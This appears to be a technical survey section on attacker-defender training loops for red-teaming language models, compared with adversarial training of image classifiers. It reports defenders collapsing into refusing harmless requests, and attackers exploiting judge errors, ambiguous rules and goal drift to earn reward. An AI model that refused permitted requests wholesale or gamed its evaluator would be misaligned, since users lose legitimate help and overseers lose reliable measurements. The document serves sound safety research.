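Suppose a GAN's real data consist of two pictures, a 3 and an 8, in equal numbers, and the generator produces only the 3, a failure called mode collapse. The best discriminator then gives the 3 a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 of being real and the 8 a probability of 1. The value of the game is about −0.955, and the generator could lower it to −1.386 by producing both pictures equally often. But this calculation assumes that the discriminator responds fully to every change. During a generator update, the discriminator's weights stay fixed, so the generator does best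 by producing whichever picture currently scores higher. It may switch back and forth between the 3 and the 8 as the discriminator adapts, without ever producing both at the same time.

If a GAN trained on handwritten digits stops generating 8s, the dataset still contains them, so the discriminator scores 8s highly and pushes the generator to produce them again. An attack-defense loop has no such dataset, and an attack that always works already earns the full reward, so the reward doesn't push the attacker to find other attacks.

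Zheng and colleagues show that without any reward for variety, the attacker in their game ends up sending a single prompt, the one that the defender handles worst. They also analyze a version with a bonus for entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker sends prompt x. H is zero if the attacker always sends the same prompt and highest if it sends all prompts equally often. Against a given defender, an attacker that minimizes the average safety score r minus γH sends each prompt with a probability proportional to exp(−r(x)/γ). With γ = 0.1 and two prompts that score 0.2 and 0.3, it sends the first 73% of the time. Without the bonus it would send only the first.

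Attacks can lose diversity long before training reaches an equilibrium. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded every attack in a training loop to find where this loss begins. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If only one of the 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. After standardization, the success counts as +3.87 and each failure as −0.26, so the update pushes the attacker strongly toward the one successful attack.

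The successful attacks resembled each other more than the attacks as a whole did. Even against an unchanged defender, new attacks most similar to an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those most similar to an earlier failure, so an attacker that learns from success gains by imitating its past successes. The size of the updates explained little of the narrowing of the attacks. Tava considers the success-only reward the likely cause, but ran each setup only once and did not try a different reward.

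### What a learning defender changes

A defender that keeps learning can adapt to repeated attacks, so self-play should produce more varied ones. Liu and colleagues compared about 250 attacks from Self-RedTeam's self-play attacker with a similar number from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender embedded the request in a detailed narrative in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

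They also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the tactics in bits. Four tactics used equally often give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with the fixed defender. The difference was smaller when the attacker rewrote only harmless requests, with an entropy of 2.29 for self-play and 1.71 with the fixed defender.

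Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all the versions Liu and colleagues tracked, although its defender was learning too. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the variety comes from the two sides learning together and not from any particular part of the training.

Other experiments suggest that a learning defender delays the narrowing but does not prevent it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, against each other in three runs. The study measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents an attack's meaning. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's gives the share of the original variety that remains.

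After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the spread was between 0.61 and 0.63 times its original value in all three runs. The success rate of the attacker's first attempt against the untrained defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the spread had first increased to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value, so an experimenter who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that training increases variety.

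In the later study, the attacker that faced a learning defender retained 89% of its original variety after 12 iterations, while the attacker that faced a frozen defender retained 50%. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' on the direction of the effect but not on its permanence. The disagreement could have several explanations, including that the two teams measured variety differently and that Self-RedTeam's attacker also earned a reward for keeping each request's label.

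The game alone did not reliably help in Zheng and colleagues' experiments either. They measured how varied each attacker's prompts were and how often the prompts worked on three other models. The table shows the results for rewritten prompts from Anthropic's collection.

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 0.95 | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning against a fixed defender | 0.52 | 37.7% |
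| The same, with a diversity reward | 0.88 | 33.6% |
| Two-player game | 0.52 | 45.1% |
| The same, with a diversity reward | 0.70 | 48.6% |

On these prompts, the game made the attacks more effective but no more varied. It raised the diversity score on the two other sets of prompts, from 0.40 to 0.47 and from 0.49 to 0.66.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes AdvGRPO, another loop in which both sides learn, and reports that its attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request. The researchers tried to make the attacker's token choices more random. One method increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and another left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can choose different words and still tell the same kind of story, so the researchers expect a remedy will have to reward different strategies rather than different tokens. They suggest the attacks' lack of variety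 may explain why the defender did poorly against the DAN jailbreaks.

### Several defenders at once

A training loop can also vary the attacker's opponent. In preliminary runs at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found that self-play with a single defender often produced an attacker that used a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to probe each for its weaknesses.

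Suppose one attack works 90% of the time against the first of two defenders and 10% against the second, while another attack has the opposite rates. An attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds 50% of the time on average. If it finds out which defender it faces before choosing, it succeeds 90% of the time. But if a third attack works 95% of the time against both, the attacker can collapse to using only that one. Adding defenders therefore helps only if they have different weaknesses. Saved past opponents can supply some of this variety if they differ enough.

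Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks it found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which shows that the attacker had adapted to its opponents. The attacks on any one defender may still not have been varied, because an attacker with a single trick for each of the nine could produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues give no diversity figures for the single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

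### Rewarding variety directly

A novelty reward gives the attacker a higher score for texts that differ from its earlier ones. Repeating a successful attack then earns less reward, even if the defender never learns to stop it. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) took this idea from research on exploration, in which a program is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. They report that their attacker covered more kinds of test prompt than existing methods and was at least as effective.

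Zheng and colleagues' diversity reward works in a similar way, but their table shows a possible drawback. Against a fixed defender, the reward raised the diversity score from 0.52 to 0.88 but lowered the average ASR by four points. In the game, it raised both. They found that a moderate weight was best for the defender. Too small a weight lets the attacker repeat itself, while too large a weight rewards novel texts that don't work.

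*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) argues that even with novelty rewards, existing attackers either collapsed or failed to find effective attacks. It proposes training the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward:

p(x) = R(x)/Z,

where R(x) is the reward for attack x and Z the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If three attacks have rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker should use them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This gives the attacker something that most attack-defense loops lack and a GAN generator has, a distribution to match. If the defender learns as well, however, the rewards change and the distribution moves with them.

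The method, called a generative flow network or GFlowNet, cannot calculate Z by adding up the rewards of every possible text. A common solution is to estimate log Z during training and reduce the squared error

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))².

After this stage, the attacker in *Learning diverse attacks* goes through a second, smoothing phase. Its attacks worked on a wide range of models and transferred well between them. Models trained to resist these attacks also resisted attackers trained with other reinforcement-learning methods. This defensive training took place after the attacker had finished learning, so the two were not trained in a continuing loop.

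GFlowNets can suffer from mode collapse too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, say that unreliable rewards make this worse, and remove one source of instability by comparing attacks in pairs. For two attacks x and x′, the unknown Z cancels:

log[p(x)/p(x′)] = log[R(x)/R(x′)].

Suppose the rewards are 0.6 and 0.3, but the attacker uses the first attack nine times as often as the second. The left side is log 9, about 2.20, and the right side is log 2, about 0.69, so training shifts probability from the first attack to the second. The logarithm also magnifies errors in small rewards. If a judge scores the same attack 0.01 and then 0.04, the right side changes as much as it would if the score rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Kwon and colleagues therefore mask unreliable rewards, and they also add a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

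### A defender that refuses too much

A defender can collapse into refusing every request, which can be an equilibrium if the attacker sends only harmful ones. Self-RedTeam shows how well such a defender can score on safety tests. The table gives results from Liu and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The last two columns show the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests styled as jailbreaks | Plainly worded harmless requests (XSTest) |
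|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| Fixed attacks, with supervised examples | 25.9 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Self-play without private reasoning or supervised examples | 2.4 | 52.8 | 98.5 |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| Full method, with private reasoning and supervised examples | 21.4 | 93.6 | 94.9 |

Judged only by the ASR, the version without private reasoning would be the best by far, but it refused almost half of the harmless requests styled as jailbreaks. XSTest missed the problem completely. On that test, the same model answered more harmless requests than any other in the table. A test of over-refusal therefore needs harmless requests that look like the attacks in training. (Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal representations, can also combine a low ASR with heavy over-refusal.)

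Private reasoning accounts for most of the recovery, raising the share of these requests that the model answered from 52.8% to 85.2%. The supervised examples raised it further, to 93.6%. The attack success rate also rose at each step, so part of the recovery may come from a greater willingness to answer any request, rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The collapse depends on the model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 94.8% of the same harmless requests without private reasoning and 96.9% under the full method. But a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed answered only 47.0% without private reasoning, so an existing tendency to refuse cannot fully explain Llama's behavior.

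All these versions trained on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In Self-RedTeam's self-play, half the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest stay plainly worded. Without rewritten harmless requests, the defender could treat any elaborate wording as a sign of harm, as the model that MAGIC trained only on plain requests seems to have done.

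A defender trained on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests can still refuse too often, because the harmless requests improve it only if it can learn to recognize them. Private reasoning may help by letting the defender work out what a request is for before it answers. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that had no harmless requests, so it is unknown how much those requests contributed.

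When the attacker and defender share a model, refusal can also spread to the attacker. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3% of requests to write an attack during the second half of training. A copy of the model without safety training refused 7.2%, and the Qwen models refused almost none. Liu and colleagues point out that the Llama defender improved anyway, but each refusal left it with one fewer attack to train on.

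### When one side always wins

An attacker trained on relative rewards learns nothing from a request if all 16 attacks on it fail or all 16 succeed. For attacks that succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attacks contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 16, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is almost 100% at p = 0.5 but only 1.6% at p = 0.001 or p = 0.999. Larger groups raise this chance. At a success rate of 4.2%, it is 16% for a group of 4 and 50% for a group of 16.

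In Tava's three runs, the typical success rate rose from 4.2% in the first updates to 40.1% in the last, and the share of groups with unequal rewards rose from 39% to 89%. The formula predicts higher shares, 50% and almost 100%. The observed shares were probably lower because the requests differed in difficulty and some groups still had all failures or all successes. At this stage of training, the attacker was losing variety while receiving more learning signal, so neither measurement can replace the other.

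Tava's program skips an attacker update if fewer than 64 attacks carry a signal. It stops the run after six skipped updates in a row, or if an attacker that once worked well almost stops succeeding. None of the three runs triggered these rules. The rules prevent wasted updates but do not restore a signal. Restoring it requires a better prepared attacker, an easier opponent or a more informative score. For example, a judge that rates how close each attack came to succeeding can still rank 16 attacks that all failed.

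A GAN discriminator that is too strong causes a similar problem, but training the generator to maximize log D can solve it because the discriminator's scores are continuous. If the discriminator gives two fakes probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012 of being real, the generator can still learn from the difference. This change doesn't help an attacker whose judge gives both attempts a zero. It also fails in a GAN if the discriminator's raw score is flat around every fake.

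A dominant attacker is less of a problem for Tava's defender, which learns from pairs of answers instead of relative rewards. Each successful attack adds a pair that trains the defender to prefer a refusal over the harmful answer. The defender can therefore learn even if every attack succeeds, but it gets no new pairs if every attack fails.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attacker is rewarded according to the judge's verdict, so it can gain as much by misleading the judge as by breaking the defender. It can do this by drifting from the assigned goal. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewritten requests that kept their original label as harmful or harmless fell markedly, apparently to about 60%. An attacker that turns a harmless request into an openly harmful one may get a harmful answer without disguising anything.

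Self-RedTeam discourages this drift by rewarding the attacker when its rewrite keeps the original request's label. The check is coarse, because a request about hacking can become a request about propaganda and still count as harmful. The attacker trained against the fixed defender repeatedly wrote about disinformation campaigns, regardless of the original request. Drift and mode collapse can occur together, and a check on the label alone may miss both. AdvGame uses a stricter judge that discards any rewrite that changes the request's meaning.

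Attackers can also exploit ambiguous rules. In one task that Wallace and colleagues describe, the system prompt forbids emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checks the output. The attacker asks for an answer in Chinese. A reasonable defender would comply, since the rule does not seem intended to ban a language, but the program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common tricks of their attackers. These cases also harm the defender's training, because the defender can avoid the penalty only by refusing a legitimate request.

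Even a small judge error rate matters once real successes become rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the other 995. About 10 of the 15 rewarded attacks are then false successes. If one of these is the only rewarded attack in its group of 16, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a real success. The attacker can then collapse into producing attacks that exploit the judge's error.

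The attacker can also cheat by making edits that no outsider could make, for which GPT-Red receives zero reward. In image tasks, a replacement picture must preserve the facts that the defender needs for the user's request, so that the attacker can't make the task impossible. In jailbreak tasks, the program also rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation. The zero reward discourages cheating only if valid attacks sometimes earn more, because failed attacks also score zero.

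To test whether a defender has merely learned to satisfy its training judge, researchers can score it with a different judge. Self-RedTeam's gains persisted under other judges, both against outside attack methods and when Qwen3Guard replaced WildGuard in training. Liu and colleagues also say that Self-RedTeam improved on four benchmarks, including XSTest and DAN, that come with their own labels for each request.

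The benchmark evidence is weaker because the labels show only whether a request is harmful, and a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused it. The claim is also slightly too broad, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT, another of the four benchmarks, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. The results with other judges are good evidence against a trick that works only on WildGuard, but they cannot rule out mistakes that several judges share. In Liu and colleagues' safety benchmarks, for example, the classifiers read only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so all of them would miss harmful material after that point.

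Human review can catch some of these errors. When Wallace and colleagues reran human competitors' attacks on GPT-5.6, the judge recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the judge was wrong.

### Symptoms and remedies

The remedies in the table address different causes, and some conflict. A stronger novelty reward, for instance, can encourage attacks that drift from the goal.

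| Symptom | What to measure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker repeats one tactic | Share of the commonest tactic, effective number of tactics, distance between attacks on the same request | Defenders with different weaknesses, a novelty reward, or sampling in proportion to reward |
| Defender refuses harmless requests | Share answered, including harmless requests styled as attacks | Disguised harmless requests in training, private reasoning, supervised examples |
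| Attacker refuses to write attacks | Share of rewriting requests refused | A separate attacker, or a starting model without safety training |
| One side always wins | Share of groups with unequal rewards | Larger groups, a better prepared attacker, an easier opponent or graded scores |
| Attacks drift from the goal | Share that keep the original meaning as well as the label | Reject attacks that change the meaning |
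| Judge penalizes reasonable answers | Human review of recorded successes, agreement with a second judge | Clarify the rule, correct the checking program or remove the task |
| Attacker makes invalid edits | Share of attacks that fail the validity checks | Limit what the attacker can edit, and score invalid attacks below valid failures |

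## Comparison with adversarial training of classifiers

Researchers trained image classifiers against attacks before anyone ran attack-defense loops on language models. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ship" or "truck". Attacks on classifiers have an exact mathematical definition, so this work shows what adversarial training can achieve when conditions are much more favorable than they are for text.

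### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice no difference. For example, shifting each color value in a photograph of a ship by at most 3% of its range can make a classifier label it a truck.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed deciding in advance which changes an attacker may make, and then training the classifier against the worst of them. Their objective is

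min over θ: E[max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where x is an image, y its correct class, θ the classifier's weights, δ the change to the image and S the set of allowed changes. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximization attacks one image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on attacked images.

S usually contains every change that moves each color value by at most ε. The largest amount by which a change moves any color value is called its ℓ∞ norm. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a common limit is ε = 8, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.

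A classifier with a low enough loss on this objective is safe from every allowed change, because the maximum covers them all.

### One step on a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier reads only three pixels and computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.6.

The classifier labels an image "ship" if its score s is positive and "truck" if s is negative. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) shows a ship. Its score is 0.45, so the classifier is right, and the loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), is 0.493.

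The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is (−0.78, 0.39, −0.19), so the loss rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the second gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only these signs and moves every pixel to its limit:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) = (0.4, 0.6, 0.3).

The score falls to −0.25, the loss rises to 0.826, and the classifier predicts "truck". The drop of 0.7 equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5). No allowed change can lower the score further, because every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction that lowers it.

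In a real image, thousands of such changes add up. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs, has 3,072 color values. If every value had a weight of 0.05, an attacker with ε = 8/255 could lower the score by 4.8.

The outer step then trains the classifier on the attacked image. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step changes the weights to 2.11, −0.83 and 0.58, and the constant to −0.32. The attacked image now scores 0.20, so the classifier labels it a ship. The original image scores 0.91, and under the new weights allowed changes can lower that score by at most 0.71, so none of them can make the new classifier mislabel this image.

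### Projected gradient descent and its record

In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the edge. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, the first step may take it to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, so the projection sets it to 0.53.

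PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. To see how close it gets, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

Their best CIFAR-10 network was trained against seven-step PGD. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step PGD attack altered them with ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. On MNIST, they allowed much larger changes, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under their strongest one. A single FGSM step reduced an undefended network's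 accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks later results. It tests models with AutoAttack, which the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, describes as an ensemble of attacks, some with access to the model's internals and some without. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
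| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Leading model | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. Years of work on a ten-class problem have produced large gains, but an attacker can still make the best model misclassify more than a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader classifies only 42.66% of attacked images correctly.

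### An attacker that keeps nothing between inputs

PGD solves the inner problem from scratch for every image. Because it has no weights of its own, training cannot make it lose the ability to produce an old attack or bias it toward a particular one. A learned attacker's tendencies persist from one request to the next. For example, Self-RedTeam's attacker tended to write detailed narratives when it trained against a fixed defender.

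A fresh search for the best attack can also prevent the cycling that occurs when two learners keep adapting to each other. Suppose a defense prompt can screen for attackers who pose as administrators or for attacks hidden in stories, but not both. If the defender screens for administrators with probability q, a story attack succeeds with probability q and an administrator attack with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.8, the best attack is a story, so the defender takes a small step to q = 0.75. A story is still best there, so the defender lowers q again. The best attack changes at q = 0.5, and from then on q stays within about one step of that equilibrium.

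This works because the attacker always responds with its best attack and the defender changes only a little each time. The defender then reduces a single quantity, its loss under the worst attack. If the defender instead switched completely to whatever stopped the latest attack, the cycle would return.

Mądry and colleagues justify the small step with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the theorem lets the defender treat the worst attack as fixed when calculating the gradient. It doesn't strictly apply here, because their networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Still, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

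With text, running a new search for each input takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues report that some earlier methods took hours to find a single attack. Wallace and colleagues write that searches for token strings often require many queries and access to the model's internals, and that the results transfer poorly to new models. A trained attacker does most of this work in advance.

### Generators that attack classifiers

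A few adversarial training methods for image classifiers also use a learned attacker. In the Generative Adversarial Trainer (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017), a generator network receives the gradient of the classifier's loss for an image and turns it into a perturbation. The classifier learns to label both the original and the perturbed image correctly, and the two networks train alternately.

AdvGAN (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) also trains a generator to perturb images, but against a classifier whose weights stay fixed. A discriminator compares the perturbed images with real ones, which pushes the generator to keep them looking natural. Once trained, the generator can attack a new image in a single pass without querying the classifier.

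AdvGAN is a GAN because it has real data and a discriminator, but it is not an attack-defense loop because its defender never learns. The Generative Adversarial Trainer is an attack-defense loop, but it has no discriminator to separate real images from generated ones. PGD training is neither, since its attacker follows the same procedure for every image. The deciding criterion is whether the attacker keeps something it has learned, such as weights or a pool of prompts, when it moves to the next input. By this criterion, SecPO is closer to PGD training than to self-play, although it works on text, because its attacker model stays fixed and starts a new search for every example.

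For images, a learned attacker has brought no obvious advantage. LAS-AT (2022) trains a second network to choose the settings of the gradient attack for each image. On RobustBench, its WideResNet-34-10 version classifies 56.26% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial weight perturbation (2020), which has no such network, reaches 56.17% with the same architecture. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019) uses a generator and reaches 34.95%, less than the 44.04% for PGD training, but its classifier is much smaller. Learned attackers may matter more for text because PGD is not available there.

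### What the attacker may change

The ℓ∞ limit is easy to enforce, since a program can check every pixel and bring any that exceeds the limit back within it. But the limit is only a stand-in for the real requirement that the image still show the same thing, and it fails if ε is too large. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, so no classifier could achieve this, and the attack in that paper's test must have been too weak.

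Text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while adding a page of fiction can leave its aim unchanged. Training loops therefore limit the attacker by meaning, as when AdvGame's judge rejects rewrites that change the seed prompt's meaning, or by access, as when GPT-Red may edit only one tool response. A program can enforce an access limit exactly, but enforcing a limit on meaning requires another judgment that can be wrong.

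A shared limit also makes a leaderboard possible. The models in the CIFAR-10 table are all tested against changes of about the same size, so their scores are comparable. Loops have no agreed set of allowed attacks or agreed judge, so teams report different results even for the same untrained model on the same benchmark.

However, robustness within a norm is little evidence of robustness to attackers who ignore it. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded its training value. Attackers can also ignore the norm by rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. An access limit such as GPT-Red's can match a real attacker's situation more closely, because an outsider who controls one web page can write anything on it.

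### Exact labels and a fallible judge

In adversarial training of classifiers, every training image comes with its correct class, and a change within the limit should not alter that class. A program checks whether an attack worked by comparing the classifier's answer with the label, so a stronger search finds more real failures. In a loop that trains attack and defense prompts, a language-model judge can count a failed attack as a success, so a stronger attacker can also become better at finding the judge's mistakes.

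The classifier's loss is informative even when an attack fails. In the three-pixel example, an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score only from 0.45 to 0.10, so the classifier still outputs "ship". But the loss rises from 0.493 to 0.644, so the attacker can tell it moved in the right direction. In a loop where the attacker receives only 1 for success and 0 for failure, it would learn nothing from such an attempt.

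### Certificates

The three-pixel example ended with a certificate, a proof that no allowed change to a particular input can alter the answer. The proof was simple because a linear classifier's score can drop by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For deep networks, programs can work layer by layer to calculate conservative bounds on the output, and some researchers train networks to keep these bounds tight.

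RobustBench lists one such network, which is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images. It classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the leading model's share.

Without a proof, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. The model MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. That score would put it first, but a better attack reduced it to 73.10%. Another model's score also fell under a better attack, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

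Attack-defense loops for language models offer no certificates of this kind. Self-RedTeam's theorem describes a defender at equilibrium, and nobody can check whether a trained model has reached it. Outside these loops, a limited guarantee is possible if the attacker can add only up to a fixed number of tokens. In erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a filter examines the request and shorter versions with tokens removed, and blocks the request if any version looks harmful. If an attacker appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and the filter checks every version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, one of those versions is the original request. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the filter recognizes undisguised requests, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole text.

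### Lost accuracy and over-refusal

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, close to the 7.9-point loss in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 work. The average loss was 8.52 points on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no accuracy figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss falls to 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly to 7.92 on CIFAR-10.

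Over-refusal in a loop that trains attack and defense prompts is the nearest equivalent to the accuracy that classifiers lose in adversarial training, and the extreme cases are very similar. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image the same class. Ordinary training would have made these networks accurate, but they had too little capacity to be both accurate and robust. A language model that refuses everything also gives a single answer that no attack can exploit.

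The milder cases differ because a robust classifier's extra mistakes can involve any pair of classes, whereas over-refusal is a single kind of mistake that a developer can train against with harmless requests. Self-RedTeam's largest model answered 96.9% of the harmless requests styled as jailbreaks, down from 99.2% before training. This loss is much smaller than that of most robust classifiers.

But that model still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Classifiers tend to lose less accuracy when trained to resist weaker attacks. Bunzel found an average loss of only 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 for a weaker type of attack, which limits the total change to an image rather than the largest change to any one pixel. If a loop does little harm to a model's ordinary performance, that may be partly because it leaves the model open to many attacks.

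### Catastrophic overfitting

Seven PGD steps require seven extra gradient calculations for each update, so researchers have long tried to train with one step. Mądry and colleagues found that training with FGSM, a one-step method, failed at large ε. The network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produced, classified ordinary images poorly and had no resistance to PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, made one-step training work by starting each attack from a random point within the perturbation limit. They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. After a period of normal training, accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high.

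As a simplified example, suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 with no change, 3.0 halfway to the perturbation limit and 0.1 at the limit. The one-step attack jumps to the limit, where the classifier has already learned to be right, so training on the result corrects almost nothing. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the halfway point, where the loss is 3.0.

Better one-step methods postpone the problem but do not always prevent it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a later method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100 at four increasing perturbation sizes. At the first three sizes, its accuracy under AutoAttack (22.68%, 14.57% and 10.30%) was close to that of training with ten PGD steps (23.78%, 15.61% and 10.93%). At the largest size, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while ten-step PGD training reached 4.13%.

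Like a classifier trained on one-step attacks, a language model trained on fixed attacks can look best against the weak opponent it trained with, though the effect is milder. When Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed attacks, it quickly reached an almost perfect rate of harmless responses during training, while a defender trained through self-play started poorly and improved slowly. On new tests, the self-play defender resisted more attacks in most cases.

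This defender did not collapse, since it still resisted new attacks better than the untrained model did. This is possibly because a classifier can shape its loss very precisely around a single gradient step, while even a repetitive attacker varies its wording. A sudden collapse could go unnoticed, because it would not show up in the success rate of the loop's own attacker. Wong and colleagues checked for collapse by regularly running PGD on a small batch of training images, and stopped training when accuracy fell. A loop can do the same with a stronger attacker that takes no part in training.

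### Robust overfitting

A classifier can also overfit to its training images when the attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then declined while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Long training usually does much less harm in ordinary deep learning.

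They stopped training at the peak and found that this matched nearly all the gains that newer training methods had reported over PGD. On RobustBench, their model classifies 53.42% of attacked images correctly, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Their network is also twice as wide, so stopping early explains only part of the difference. More data also helps. Each of the five leading models either trained on at least 50 million synthetic images or builds on a model that did.

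A stronger attack prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which occurs because there are too few training images.

The seeds or tasks in an attack-defense loop correspond to the images in classifier training. Self-RedTeam's attacker keeps writing new disguises, but for a fixed collection of 26,000 plain requests. A defender could become more robust on the subjects in this collection than on others, and testing it with new disguises for the same seeds would not reveal the difference. To detect this, a researcher would need to hold out seeds as well as attacks and test saved versions of the defender on them throughout training.

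Prompt-level loops show only weak signs of overfitting, such as the small drop in adv-ICL's math score after the third round of training. Weight-level loops have far more capacity to memorize their training sets because they adjust billions of parameters.

### Attacks on the numbers inside a language model

PGD can change the numbers that represent words inside a language model, although it cannot change the words themselves. An attacker could not send the altered numbers as a message, but the training program can feed them directly into the model, so they can still serve as attacks during training.

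Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. In simplified form, the program takes the numbers e that represent a harmful request and finds the change δ, within a limit ε, that makes a harmful answer most likely. The model then learns to refuse anyway by lowering

−log p(refusal | e + δ),

while it also trains on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. On five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this training increased resistance to real text attacks such as GCG and PAIR, although the models had trained only against changes to numbers.

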